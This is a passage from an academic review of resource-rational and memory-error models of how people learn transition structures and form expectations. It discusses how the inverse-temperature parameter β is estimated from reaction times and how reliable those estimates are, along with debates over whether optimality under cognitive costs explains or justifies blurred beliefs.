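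When people judged the size of an angle, by contrast, there was no strong evidence against fixed capacity at either prize level (p = 0.45 and 0.72), and accuracy often did not improve when the reward rose. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may reach their perceptual limit in this task even when the reward is low. It is also possible that greater precision would have taken more effort than even the higher rewards justified.

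Expectation in the key-pressing experiments may be more like judging an angle than counting balls. People can count more accurately by counting for longer, but in these experiments the next stimulus appears as soon as the participant presses the right key, and extra effort may do little to help them remember which event came before. If so, β would describe a limit on memory and would hardly change with pay. The results on perception therefore support adjustable precision in general, but they don't show that the rate of memory slips is adjustable.

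People do not always adjust their attention in the predicted direction. In *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), participants were predicted to acquire less information themselves when they expected better information from others, but they did not. Certain unusual costs could produce this behaviour, though the researchers saw no obvious reason why their task would have such a cost. They suggest a simpler explanation, which is that participants with highly paid peers had themselves practised for high pay and may have kept making the same effort afterwards.

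Time pressure is a weaker test than pay because almost any theory predicts that people do worse with less time. What people give up is more informative. In the panels that Lindig-León and colleagues' participants saw, one feature carried about 0.22 bits about the correct class, another 0.17 and the third none, so a person short of capacity should give up the second feature before the first. Participants came to rely on a single feature, and a model with a separate limited channel for each feature best described how they did so.

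Studies of memory load provide better evidence that capacity can vary, since total precision seems to have grown with the number of items in the experiments that van den Berg and Ma analysed. But those experiments tested memory for colours and similar features, not for the order of events. A closer test for expectation would have people follow a transition network while remembering a list of digits. If the extra load makes it harder to recall the previous event precisely, the fitted β should fall.

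### Effort and energy

The word "cost" suggests that precise information should feel effortful or use more energy. In *Mental Effort and Information-Processing Costs*, Trujillo (2019) tested for this link with two tasks, one of which required more information processing. In both, people sorted striped patterns into categories that differed in the angle and spacing of the stripes. Trujillo estimated an inverse temperature from each person's choices, took it as a measure of the resources they used, and compared it with their ratings of mental workload.

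People with a higher inverse temperature reported a greater workload, but only in the more demanding task. The inverse temperature was also related to an index calculated from electrical recordings of the brain. Trujillo calls this index free energy, a term from a wider theory of brain function that does not refer to the calories a brain uses. The study gives limited support for a link between precision and felt effort, and none for a link between precision and metabolism. The evidence is correlational, so people who tried harder may have both chosen more consistently and reported more work.

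The general argument for a metabolic cost is that brains use a lot of energy. Baryshnikov and Onaran (2026), in *Efficiency-Complexity Tradeoff and Constrained Percolation*, cite research indicating that information processing takes a significant share of an animal's energy budget and that energy limits shape how neurons represent the world. A metabolic account of β also needs evidence that a precise expectation uses more energy than a vague one, because a brain could use a lot of energy overall even if the two used the same amount.

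Erasing one bit at body temperature requires at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but this physical minimum doesn't determine how much energy the brain uses per bit. The whole brain uses roughly 20 joules every second. Neurons use far more than the minimum, and how much more depends on how they represent the information, so two equally informative memories could use very different amounts of energy. If precision is limited instead because memory and attention are needed for other things, as Lieder and Griffiths propose, measuring energy use may not reveal that limit at all.

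### Complexity as length of description

Another approach measures complexity by how much a person must store to describe a pattern. Suppose fifteen lights in a row come on one at a time, in an order that always repeats. A person who has learned the order is certain which light comes next, so a cost on precise expectations is at its highest, whatever the order. But a cost on description length is lower when the lights come on from left to right, because the person can store a short rule instead of the list of fifteen items that a scrambled order needs.

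The simplest way to shorten a description is chunking, or storing a group of events as one unit. *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo Learning Patterns and Abstractions from Perceptual Sequences* (Wu, 2025) reports that people in a serial reaction-time task adapted to the chunks in a sequence and traded accuracy for speed in a resource-rational way.

Programs can express more than chunks. In *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026) model a person who learns a melody by finding a short program that reproduces it. The learner minimises

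number of wrong notes + λ × length of the program

where λ is the cost weight. Someone who hears D, E, F, B might store "go up from D", which is short but ends on G instead of B. If several more Bs follow, the learner can go back and revise the program to a rise followed by a repeated note. The model limits both how many programs the learner can try and how far back the learner can revise, so finding a good description has a cost separate from storing it.

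The learner also keeps two libraries of useful programs, one for the current melody and one for all melodies so far. Referring to a stored program takes less space than writing it out again, so what someone has already learned affects which new melodies are simple for them. This makes the model depend on the order of experience.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 96 people online. Each person heard five melodies in segments of about 15 notes, copied each segment with visual cues, and then played it from memory. Participants got 46% of the notes wrong, compared with 64% for a model that used only the probability of each note given the one before. The most common identifiable errors were simplifications, in which the recalled notes had a shorter program than the real ones. These were about five times as common as mistaken repetitions of earlier material. However, the researchers used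 the program language to decide what counted as a simplification, so this comparison is partly circular as evidence for the theory.

Reaction times provide more independent evidence. People played notes in quick runs of about five, separated by longer pauses, and they tended to slow down where the model started a new part of its program (p < 0.001). The model with two libraries also fitted 53 of the 96 participants better than any of its rivals, which were a model with one library, a grammar that does not learn, and models that use only chunks or repeated notes. In simulations, when this model fitted a learner's data best, it had generated the data 76% of the time.

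The evidence that earlier melodies change how complex later ones are for people is less clear. The two-library model's program length for each segment predicted how many mistakes people made, but so did the length calculated by the grammar that never learns. The study also did not compare its program learner with a model that makes memory slips or one that stores long-range forecasts. The program learner's advantage over a model of one-step transitions does not rule out either alternative, because both combine transitions over many steps.

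Description length could also explain some of the distortions in the network experiments. For someone who knows the general pattern of the modular network, recording which of the fifteen events belong together takes about 17 bits. Recording which two events in each cluster are the boundary nodes, and which neighbouring cluster each one leads to, takes another 13. A person who leaves out those 13 bits will expect the impossible step between two boundary nodes in the same cluster and underrate the real steps between clusters, much as Benjamin and colleagues' listeners did. But this person has no reason to respond more slowly to within-cluster steps that involve a boundary node, a small difference that Lynn and colleagues reported and that memory slips predict.

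The two kinds of cost would be easier to separate with repeating cycles. One group could learn a cycle of fifteen events in a regular order, and another group the same events in a scrambled order. The two cycles are identical as transition networks except for their labels, so the memory-error model predicts equally blurred expectations for both at a given β. If the cost depends on description length, people should form sharper expectations in the regular cycle, and the difference should shrink once the second group has learned the scrambled order as a few familiar chunks.

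## What the inverse temperature measures in one person

An experiment on whether β rises with pay or falls under mental load needs a reliable estimate of β for each participant. Most existing estimates come from reaction times. *Structure from noise* (Lynn, Kahn and Bassett, 2018), an early version of the paper that introduced the memory-error model, showed how to fit β to one person's responses. The published version refined the method.

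### From reaction times to β

The fit uses reaction times adjusted for the key combination, practice and recency, as in the group comparisons. Lynn and colleagues exclude responses slower than two seconds, which leaves about 910 trials per person.

Next, they choose a trial value of β and run the counting rule on the exact sequence the person saw. They use the tallies from just before event t to calculate its expected probability, a(t), which they call the person's anticipation. In the sequence X, Y, Z, X, Y, the anticipation of the second Y is 0.57 if β is 0.69 and 0.81 if β is 1.61.

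The predicted reaction time is then

r(t) = r₀ + r₁·a(t)

The intercept r₀ is the reaction time for an event the person thought impossible. The slope r₁ is the change in reaction time from an event thought impossible to one thought certain, so it should be negative.

Lynn and colleagues choose the β, r₀ and r₁ that minimise the squared difference between predicted and observed reaction times. For any given β, ordinary linear regression finds the best r₀ and r₁ directly, so they only have to search for β. They try 100 values between 0.0001 and 10, then adjust the best one in small steps until the error stops falling. They also check the limits β → 0 and β → ∞.

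Adjusting the reaction times for recency before estimating the effect of anticipation biases the fit, because recency and anticipation overlap and the adjustment does not remove recency from a(t). If the adjustments account for 30% of the variation in a(t), the fitted slope will be 30% too shallow. The estimate of β will also tend towards values whose predictions overlap less with recency. Estimating all the effects together for each candidate value of β would avoid both problems.

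The early version of the paper did not adjust for recency, but the published version did. The average β hardly changed between them (0.31 to 0.30), while the average slope became about a third shallower (−1,127 ms to −735 ms). Some of what first looked like expectation was probably recency, though the adjustment may also have removed some real expectation.

### Why different values can fit equally well

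A low β makes all expectations more alike, but a steeper slope can produce the same reaction times from the small differences that remain. In the modular network, every β in the table below reproduces the 35 ms slowdown at cluster boundaries, given the right slope. The calculation uses the memory-error formula for a long sequence.

| β | Expected probability within clusters, minus between | Slope needed for a 35 ms slowdown | Predicted slowdown for interior–boundary steps, against interior–interior |
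|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 points | −36,000 ms | 9.5 ms |
| 0.05 | 3.3 points | −1,070 ms | 9.8 ms |
| 0.30 | 6.4 points | −550 ms | 10.8 ms |
| 1.00 | 4.4 points | −800 ms | 12.8 ms |

Only the last column helps identify β, and it changes by about 3 ms over a thousandfold range of β. If a person's reaction times typically vary by 150 ms around the prediction, the standard error of the difference in the last column is about 11 ms with 910 trials, so detecting a change of 3 ms would take roughly fifty times as many trials. Even the 35 ms slowdown would be about twice its standard error in one person.

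As the tallies grow, a(t) changes from trial to trial in a way that depends on β, which gives the fit a little information beyond these averages. But these changes are largest in the first 500 trials, which the analysis leaves out.

The lattice provides even less information. It has two kinds of link, and at β = 0.30 their expected probabilities differ by only 1.6 points. More than half of the sequences that Lynn and colleagues fitted came from the lattice.

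When r₁ is near zero, β cannot be estimated reliably. The predicted reaction time is close to r₀ whatever a(t) is, so every β gives nearly the same error. With a slope of −50 ms, for example, the predicted slowdown at cluster boundaries is at most about 3 ms. The search will still return a value for β, but chance variation in the reaction times will largely determine it. The discount factors that Nussenbaum and colleagues fitted to younger participants have the same weakness.

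An analyst can at least identify some absurd fits from the slope. Taken literally, a slope of −36,000 ms means that a person would respond 36 seconds faster to an event with probability 1 than to one with probability 0. Ruling out such slopes in advance would also rule out the very low values of β that depend on them.

### What the fits found

*Neurophysiological Evidence for Cognitive Map Formation during Sequence Learning* (Stiso, Lynn and colleagues, 2022) used the same method with a simpler task. Participants pressed one of ten keys on each of 1,000 trials, in a sequence that followed either a network of two clusters or a ring. Some took part online, and others were epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The table compares the study's results with those of Lynn and colleagues.

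| Data | β → 0 | β → ∞ | Other values | Average of the other values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynn and colleagues, random walks | 73 of 358 sequences | 40 | 245 | 0.30 |
| Lynn and colleagues, Hamiltonian walks | 19 of 120 people | 20 | 81 | 0.61 |
| Stiso and colleagues, online | 14 of 47 people | 6 | 27 | 0.94 |
| Stiso and colleagues, patients | 1 of 11 people | 2 | 8 | 0.17 |

The first row counts sequences because 72 of the 286 people responded to both networks. Lynn and colleagues interpret β → ∞ as accurate counting and β → 0 as having no notion of the transition structure. The method can't establish that either interpretation is true of one person, since someone whose expectations hardly affect their speed could fall in any column.

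Stiso and colleagues offer some evidence that the two extremes mean different things. In their online group, people with β at infinity started more slowly and sped up more than people with β at zero (p = 0.01 for the difference in learning), but the comparison involved only 20 people. The search can return a β above zero from noise alone, so their argument that patients must have learned the network because most had such a β is weak. The patients showed no significant slowdown at cluster boundaries (p = 0.36), although only nine of the thirteen saw the network with clusters.

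The averages of 0.17 and 0.94 were not significantly different (p = 0.53). In groups this small, a few high values can dominate the average. The eight patients with intermediate values ranged from 0.024, where the average memory slip is 41 events, to 0.43, where it is about two.

### Averages of β and η

In the larger data set of Lynn and colleagues, 434 people completed 518 tasks and the average discount factor η was 0.80. This is compatible with an average β of 0.30, even though η = e^(−β) gives a β of 0.22 when η is 0.80, because the average of e^(−β) is not the same as e raised to minus the average β. For example, if nine people have a β of 0.1 and one has a β of 2.1, their average β is 0.30, but their average η is 0.83, which corresponds to a β of only 0.19.

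The extreme fits can change the average even more. An infinite β cannot be averaged with other values, but it converts to an η of 0, which can. The patients' eight intermediate values of β average 0.17. Converting all eleven patients' values to η gives an average of 0.71, which corresponds to a β of 0.34, twice as high. In the larger data set, 10% of fits had η near 0 and 21% had η near 1, so the average depends heavily on whether it includes them.

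The median avoids both problems because the middle person stays in the middle after the conversion. The eleven patients have a median β of 0.17 and a median η of 0.84, which correspond exactly.

None of this explains the β of 0.06 that Benjamin and colleagues attribute to the study by Lynn and colleagues. All the averages in that study lie between 0.30 and 0.61, and an average η of 0.80 does not correspond to 0.06 either. Benjamin and colleagues describe the figure only as an earlier estimate from a comparable task. A misplaced decimal point in 0.61 could explain the figure, but that is a guess.

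The mistake, if it is one, hardly affected their conclusions, because their listeners' choices fitted almost equally well at any β between 0.0001 and 0.1. But an average of 0.30 is outside that range, so the listeners may really have had a lower β than the people who pressed keys.

One possible reason is the speed of the sequence. The listeners heard about four sounds a second, while the two groups tested by Stiso and colleagues had median response times of 0.6 and 0.7 seconds. If memory traces fade at a fixed rate per second, a β of 0.30 per event at 0.7 seconds per event is equivalent to about 0.12 per sound, which is much closer to the listeners' range. If people instead make mistakes at a fixed rate per event, β should not depend on speed.

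This matters for individual differences because participants in the key-pressing tasks set their own pace. If traces fade with time, someone who takes twice as long to respond will have twice the β, even if their traces fade at the same rate per second as everyone else's. Experimenters could test this by controlling the interval between events and varying it.

### Is β a trait?

If β is a trait of the person, it should be similar across tasks and occasions. Lynn and colleagues compared two estimates of β, one from each participant's n-back responses and one from their reaction times in the modular network. Of the 150 people who did the n-back task, 88 went on to the reaction-time task. The researchers excluded anyone with a β of zero or infinity. Among the rest, the rank correlation between the two estimates was 0.28 (p = 0.047).

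A correlation of 0.28 means that one ranking accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. If the test was two-sided, the p-value implies a sample of roughly 50 people and a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.5. Correct answers raise the n-back estimate, so people who pay closer attention might score higher on both tasks, whether or not they make fewer memory slips.

The two tasks could measure the same thing and still correlate weakly, because random error in either measure weakens the correlation. If each measure had a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half of its variation reflected real differences between people, even a perfect underlying relation would appear as a correlation of 0.5. An observed correlation of 0.28 would then correspond to an underlying correlation of 0.56. Estimating how closely the two measures are related therefore requires knowing the reliability of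 each.

The 72 people who responded to both the modular network and the lattice could provide a first estimate of how reliable β is. They completed the two tasks one after the other, so anyone with a stable β should have similar values in both. But the lattice provides so little information that a weak match might only show that it is a poor task for measuring β.

Stiso and colleagues checked whether β was stable within a session by refitting it in windows of 500 trials, moving the window forward 100 trials each time. For some people the estimates varied widely, even though neighbouring windows shared 80% of their trials. The estimates showed no consistent rise or fall across the group (p = 0.71). The variation could come from real changes in memory or attention, but poor measurement could produce the same pattern.

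Prat-Carrabin and colleagues found more consistency in the lightning task. They fitted each person's cost weight λ separately to blocks with moderate probabilities (0.3 to 0.7) and to blocks with more extreme ones. For models with a precision cost, they compared ln(1 + λ), the rate at which old evidence fades, and found a correlation of 0.75 between the two sets of blocks on a logarithmic scale (p = 0.0001). For models with an unpredictability cost, the correlation for λ was 0.47 (p = 0.036).

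With about twenty people, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0.46 to 0.90 for the first correlation and 0.03 to 0.76 for the second. The correlations show that people differed fairly consistently during one experiment, but they don't show that people would differ in the same way a month later. They also concern the fading of old evidence, not the memory slips that β describes, and a person could be stable in one but not the other.

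Longer studies suggest that parameters of this kind change over time. Schurr and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, followed people for twelve weeks using seven tasks on learning, memory, perception and decision making. Many of the fitted parameters varied with practice and with how people felt that week. A low correlation between two sessions can therefore reflect real change as well as measurement error, and researchers need more than two sessions to tell them apart.

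### Brain recordings and individual fits

Brain recordings might show whether a fitted β describes what a person has learned. Stiso and colleagues used each patient's β to calculate an internal estimate Â, then looked for electrode contacts where activity was similar for stimuli that were strongly linked in Â. To count as a match, a contact's correlation with Â had to be higher than in at least 95 of 100 versions of the data with the trial order rearranged, and higher than its correlation with the true matrix A.

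Forty-six contacts (5.0%) matched. The first condition alone would produce about 5% by chance, and the second should reduce that somewhat, so the overall count is little better than chance. The proportion was higher in some regions, including the amygdala (three of eleven contacts), but with dozens of regions and few contacts in each, some high proportions are likely by chance.

In every patient who had seen the two clusters, activity from the matching contacts separated them with at most one stimulus out of place. In two patients with a low β, the activity separated the clusters much better than Â did, so the fit may have underestimated what these patients had learned. But Stiso and colleagues had selected these contacts because their activity resembled Â, which contains traces of the clusters, so the selection explains part of the separation.

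The study also does not directly test whether individual values of β matter. Such a test would compare each patient's brain activity with the Â based on their own β and with Âs based on other patients' β. If β describes the person, the Â based on their own β should usually match best.

### β, choice temperature and noise in learning

Many psychologists also use β, and the name "inverse temperature", for a parameter that controls how consistently people choose the option they value most. That parameter describes choice temperature, the randomness in turning a belief into a response. In the memory-error model, β describes the belief itself, so someone with a low β has blurred expectations even if their responses follow those expectations perfectly.

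In the lightning task, the parameter κ serves as the choice temperature. A person who gives location A a probability of 0.67 and has a κ of 2.8 predicts A about as often as someone who gives it 0.80 and has a κ of 1.4. How often a person predicts A overall therefore cannot show whether their beliefs are imprecise or their choices are inconsistent.

Under a precision cost, λ determines how quickly the influence of earlier strikes fades, while κ multiplies the influence of recent and old strikes alike. This difference allowed Prat-Carrabin and colleagues to fit both parameters. The fitted values changed very little when they allowed for people's tendency to repeat or switch their previous response.

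The key-pressing tasks involve no such choices, but r₁ has a similar role to κ. It multiplies all differences in expectation by the same factor, and the remaining variation in reaction times reflects noise in responding. Lynn and colleagues found that people differed in how strongly the network affected their speed, which could be due to differences in β, r₁ or both.

Noise can also enter while people learn. In *Computational noise in reward-guided learning drives behavioral variability in volatile environments*, Findling and colleagues (2019) studied people who chose between options whose rewards changed over time. People often failed to choose the option that had given the largest rewards so far. Findling and colleagues attributed most of these choices to random errors in updating the value of each option, rather than to exploration or random choice, the usual explanation. These errors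 persist, unlike slips in responding, because the next update starts from the wrong value.

A person whose memory slips occur one event at a time would also have noise in learning. After 100 occurrences of an event, an expected probability of 0.18 for one of its successors would typically be off by about 0.04. The fit accounts for the part of this error that comes from the particular sequence. The rest comes from the person's own slips, which the fit leaves out because it spreads each point over several events in fixed proportions. It therefore treats the effects of those slips as noise in responding.

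Repeating a long sequence with new stimuli would help to separate blurring due to a low β from noise in learning and noise in responding. Blurring should produce the same distortions both times. Noise in learning should produce different distortions that last for many trials, and noise in responding should produce differences that disappear by the next trial.

### Checking a fitted value

Before interpreting anyone's β, researchers should test the method on simulated people. They can generate reaction times from a known β and slope, add realistic noise, and check whether the fit recovers both values. They should also simulate people with a slope of zero. If many of these fits give a β between the extremes, some of the 245 intermediate values that Lynn and colleagues found may come from people whose expectations had no measurable effect on their speed.

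Prat-Carrabin and colleagues ran a related check by simulating responses from each of their eight models and fitting all eight to them. The model that generated the responses fitted best in at least 70% of cases, and in more than 90% for most models, compared with 12.5% by chance. Fitting can therefore usually identify the right model, but the estimate of λ may still be inaccurate.

An individual β should also improve predictions of responses that were not used to estimate it. Researchers could fit all three parameters to the first 600 usable reaction times, then predict the other 310. The key test is whether this predicts better than a version that gives everyone the same β but still fits r₀ and r₁ to each person. If the two predict equally well, the differences in β may be mostly noise. Reporting the range of β values that fit almost as well as the best one would also show how uncertain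 each person's estimate is.

Another option is to estimate everyone's β together, along with the spread of values in the group. This pulls poorly measured values towards the group average, so fewer people get estimates of zero or infinity. However, a person whose reaction times provide little information about β will receive a value close to the group average.

The ring network could provide more information because a change in β affects short and long violations differently. If a person responds 38 ms more slowly to short violations than to permitted steps, the memory-error formula predicts a further delay of about 16 ms for long violations when β is 0.30, but only about 6 ms when β is 1. This 10 ms difference is three times as large as the one in the modular network. However, each person would need many more violations than the 50 in the original experiment, and if violations became common,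 people would start to learn them as part of the network.

Finally, a person's β should predict their behaviour in a second task on another day, such as an n-back task scored only by false alarms. If people with a low β make more false alarms at short lags than guessing would explain, that would support the idea that β reflects memory slips, because forecasting further ahead should not cause those errors.

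## Whether an optimum under cost explains or justifies

Even a reliable estimate of β for every participant would not settle whether people have blurred expectations because blurring is the best trade-off available to them, or whether such a trade-off makes those expectations reasonable. The two questions can have different answers, because a trade-off could make an expectation reasonable without having caused it.

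Over 1,500 trials on the modular network, a participant has seen F, one of a cluster's two boundary events, about a hundred times. G, the other boundary event, has never come next, because the network has no link between them. Yet with a β of 0.30, the memory-error formula predicts that the participant will give G a probability of 0.095 after F. The participant may be making a mistake, generalising sensibly from the rest of the cluster, or saving effort.

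### A cost for every belief

Some cost of thinking would make any belief optimal, just as some cost of waiting would justify almost any asking price for the homeowner's house. A theorist need only assume that the participant's belief costs nothing and every other belief costs an enormous amount. Nobody proposes such a cost openly, but a theorist who chooses the cost after seeing the data can approach it gradually.

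In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis made this complaint about Bayesian models, which have similar freedom in their prior beliefs and utility functions. One of their examples is a model by Weiss and colleagues of why objects seem to move more slowly at low contrast. The model assumes that the visual system expects slow movement and relies more on this expectation when the image is poor. Weiss and colleagues said they had no direct evidence for the assumption. Later experiments found that fast objects can seem to move faster at low contrast, and two proponents of the model replied that a different prior could fit that result too.

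Penalty kicks in football are another example. Goalkeepers save more penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always jump early. Bar-Eli and colleagues argued that jumping early is optimal if goalkeepers also want to avoid the shame of standing still while a goal goes in. Bowers and Davis find this reasonable but point out that if goalkeepers had waited, that would have counted as optimal too, on the assumption that they only want to prevent goals.

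*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) points out that resource-rational models include the cost of cognitive resources in the agent's utility function. These models face the same complaint, because a theorist can add such a cost as freely as he can add the goalkeepers' shame.

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* describes how people can defend a claim of optimality by invoking a trade-off after evidence contradicts it. One theory held that brain activity is always balanced exactly between order and disorder, which would make it best at transmitting information. When recordings showed that it is not, the theory's defenders could say that the brain trades the benefits of balance against those of stability or flexibility. The article recommends comparing such claims with a more modest one, here that brain activity avoids both extremes.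 For expectation, the modest claim would be that memory for the order of events is imperfect and fades with time, and a resource-rational model should have to predict more than that.

### Models that can fail

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that the complaint confuses a framework with a model. A particular model can fail, but no single experiment can refute a framework such as evolution by natural selection, which scientists judge by whether it keeps producing models whose new predictions succeed. They added that other approaches have just as much freedom, though it is less visible. Neural-network models of reading, for example, often use the logarithm of word frequency simply because it fits the data.

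The distinction holds for F and G. The memory-error formula gives G a probability of at most 0.098 after F, for any value of β. A channel model in which people store only the current cluster gives 0.15. A cost on precise beliefs raises the probability of all unseen successors of F equally, so G should gain no more than an event from another cluster. If the participant gave G a probability of 0.15, the memory-error model would be wrong, at least for that person.

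Resource rationality as a whole would not be refuted, because a theorist could switch to the channel model. Bates, Sims and Jacobs raise this problem in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths. Resource-rational theories assume a limit on time in one area, on memory in another and on communication effort in a third, and nothing restricts what may count as a limit. Bates and colleagues would use the same limit everywhere, on the amount of information a person can carry. That would make the framework easier to test, but people's accuracy in the ball-counting experiments did not follow the usual form of this information cost.

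A measured cost explains more than a fitted one. Suppose the participant gives G a probability of 0.095 in a test. Fitting β to this result gives either 0.30 or 0.11, because the formula produces 0.095 at both values. In both cases the model matches the result only because β was chosen to fit it.

Suppose the experimenter first estimates β from errors in a separate test of memory for order. If β is 0.30, the participant should treat the real step from F into the next cluster as only 1.1 times as likely as the false step to G. If β is 1, the ratio should be 2.9. The participant's choices could contradict either prediction.

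Griffiths and colleagues cite a Bayesian study in which Griffiths and Tenenbaum fixed their assumptions in advance. They collected the real distributions of various quantities, then used them to predict people's guesses about those quantities. Lieder and Griffiths want researchers to set costs in advance too, ideally using separate measurements such as processing speed or working-memory capacity. When researchers have to fit a cost, they should judge the model by its predictions about other phenomena. Lieder and Griffiths admit that measuring costs separately is difficult and that resource-rational models can be hard to refute in practice.

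A model of optimal behavior can still fail to predict what people do. In simple perceptual decisions, theorists have derived how long people should gather evidence to earn the most reward per second. Lieder and Griffiths cite Holmes and Cohen's finding that people gather evidence for longer than this. Such a result is useful because the theorists derived the optimum without assuming that people reach it, and the gap may point to a limit or an aim that the theory left out.

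### From a good fit to a reason

Even a successful prediction would not show that the participant blurs transitions because blurring is optimal. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes a formula that describes what people do from an explanation of why they do it, and the formula can be right even if the explanation is wrong. To explain why expectations follow the formula, a theorist must show that they follow it because it is optimal.

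A model with a simple fading trace fits the data equally well whether or not anything ever adjusted the rate of fading. Replying to Griffiths and colleagues, Bowers and Davis (2012) object that researchers routinely treat a good fit as evidence for both the description and the claim of optimality.

In *How could a rational analysis model explain?*, Reijula gives these models a smaller role, in which they can complement theories of mechanism by describing what an environment makes possible. Such a model could explain what a person gains by expecting G, for example by showing how often in everyday life an unseen link between two members of a cluster turns out to exist. Psychologists and neuroscientists would still have to explain how the expectation arises.

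### Who finds the best trade-off?

Working out how precisely to remember the order of events takes effort, so a person would also have to work out how much effort to put into that calculation, and so on in a regress with no obvious end. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and Pachur, who favour simple rules over optimisation, also object that each added constraint makes an optimisation problem harder. Lieder and Griffiths avoid the regress by leaving the optimising to evolution, development and learning, and they suppose that people use further simple rules to choose among the resulting procedures.

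Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that this only moves the problem. They model evolution as a search problem whose input is a list of situations, how each one appears to the organism, and the value of each action in each situation. A solution is a decision procedure of a permitted kind whose average value reaches some minimum and whose cost stays below some maximum.

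They prove that finding a good decision procedure is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as is generally assumed, no method can solve every version of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size. To explain the proof, they describe a parent who can turn any scheduling problem into a map for a child to colour with three crayons, so that no neighbouring areas match. If the child could always colour the map quickly, the parent could always find a schedule quickly. Scheduling is NP-hard, so colouring maps must be too. The proof likewise turns a problem already known to be NP-hard into the problem of finding a good decision procedure.

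The problem stays hard even when actions only have to be good enough on average. Rich and colleagues argue that the limit also applies to randomised search, so random mutation does not avoid it. By contrast, an organism that maximises expected utility in the classical way is easy to evolve, because a short program that checks every option is enough, though it may take an astronomically long time to run.

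The proof concerns every environment that could arise, so it does not show that evolution failed in the environments our ancestors faced. Rich and colleagues suspect that the real world is "friendly" in some way that keeps its problems solvable. But a theorist who relies on evolution needs to say what makes the world friendly.

The memory-error model is less vulnerable than most to this objection. Under the model's assumptions, a trace that fades by the same proportion at each step already has the best form, so only one number, β, remains to be set, and trial and error could plausibly set it. Models that require a search, such as Zhou and colleagues' model of melody learning, are more vulnerable.

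A different weakness matters more for the memory-error model. Removing the false expectation of G would save the participant only 0.14 bits of surprise per visit to F, or about 5 ms at the 32 ms per bit found in the reaction-time experiments. Lieder and Griffiths accept that when many mechanisms perform almost equally well, adaptation need not find the best one. They also say their approach is hard to apply while people are still adapting to a new environment, and every participant in these experiments was new to the network.

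The appeal to evolution also needs a biological argument. In another commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, Armin Schulz objects that they never explain why accurate thinking should increase an organism's reproduction or why effortful thinking should reduce it. Schulz partially answers this by arguing that efficient thinking saves energy in the nervous system. *More Thumbs Than Rules* reports the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's more general doubt about dividing an organism into traits and explaining each as a separate adaptation. Blurred expectations, for example, could be a by-product of memory traces that persist for some unrelated reason.

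### Acting as if

Chater and Oaksford offer another way out of the regress. Birds fly without knowing aerodynamics, and people might likewise behave as if they had calculated the best response without calculating it. Van Rooij and colleagues examine five possible meanings of "as if" and conclude that none removes the problem of intractability.

No known physical system solves NP-hard problems quickly, and claims that soap bubbles or folding proteins do so have not held up. This counts against the idea that the brain reaches the answer to such a problem physically, without computing anything. The calculation could instead be unconscious, but it would take just as many steps.

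It could also mean that evolution has done the calculation in advance, but evolution cannot have stored an answer for every situation, because people constantly meet new ones. No ancestor of the participant had to learn what follows F. At most, the participant inherited a learning rule, and applying it still requires processing the sequence.

The other two meanings are that people use rules of thumb, or that their answers fall within a guaranteed distance of the best one. Rules of thumb create a conflict within the theory. If the proposed mechanism computes something other than what the theory specifies, the two give different answers in infinitely many cases, and data that support one of them count against the other. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, had already argued that theorists should instead revise the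 theory to describe what the mechanism computes. The memory-error model meets this demand, because its counting rule and its formula lead to the same expectations in the long run.

### What the evidence supports believing

Knowing why the participant expects G would not show whether the participant should expect it. *The Bayesian boom* summarises a warning by Elqayam and Evans against arguing from how people think to how they ought to think, or the reverse. The philosopher Matteo Colombo finds some ambiguity between the two in Lieder and Griffiths, who deny that resource rationality is a new standard for judging people but later call it "a more realistic normative standard" for the debate about human rationality.

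Evidentialism, the strictest view, holds that only evidence determines what a person should believe. How much effort a belief takes to hold is no more relevant than how pleasant it is. But evidentialism does not require the participant to rule out G immediately. Nine of the ten possible pairs in the cluster are linked, so someone who knew this might start out 90% sure that F and G are linked. If they are, each successor of F has a probability of 1/5, and if they are not, 1/4. Each visit to F that leads somewhere other than G therefore multiplies the odds of a link by 0.8.

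| Visits to F without G coming next | Chance that a link exists | Probability that G comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.18 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 49% | 0.10 |
| 20 | 9% | 0.02 |
| 100 | Almost 0% | Almost 0 |

The participant's 0.095 would be about right after ten visits, but after a hundred it means ignoring most of the evidence. By this standard, the participant generalised well at first but was in error by the end.

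That verdict depends on what counts as the participant's evidence. If people blur transitions because they misremember the order of events, the participant may seem to remember F coming just before G. The belief then fits the remembered evidence, and the error is in the memory. A participant who remembers the order correctly but leaves out the missing link to keep a shorter description is ignoring evidence, and an evidentialist should object. If the participant's table contains long-range forecasts, 0.095 is a correct answer to a question about the longer run, and the mistake is to use it to prepare for the next key press. Whether the participant is rational depends partly on which mechanism is at work, and the experiments have not settled that.

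In another commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, Szollosi and Newell emphasise that people also decide what problem they are solving. A programmer fixes the purpose of a cash register in advance, but people can represent the same situation in many ways. The experimenters told participants nothing about a pattern. A participant trying to work out which events belong together would be right to associate F with G.

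### When a simple rule predicts better

Gigerenzer and colleagues judge a way of thinking by how well it suits its environment, a standard they call ecological rationality. In their view, people have a toolbox of simple rules that ignore much of the available information. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* explains that these rules can produce highly accurate judgements by exploiting features of the environment. The rules are also consistent with the principle that people ought to do something only if they can do it.

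This defence of the participant differs from the resource-rational one. A person with unlimited memory should still keep a simple rule if it predicts better than counting, but should abandon it if it only saves effort.

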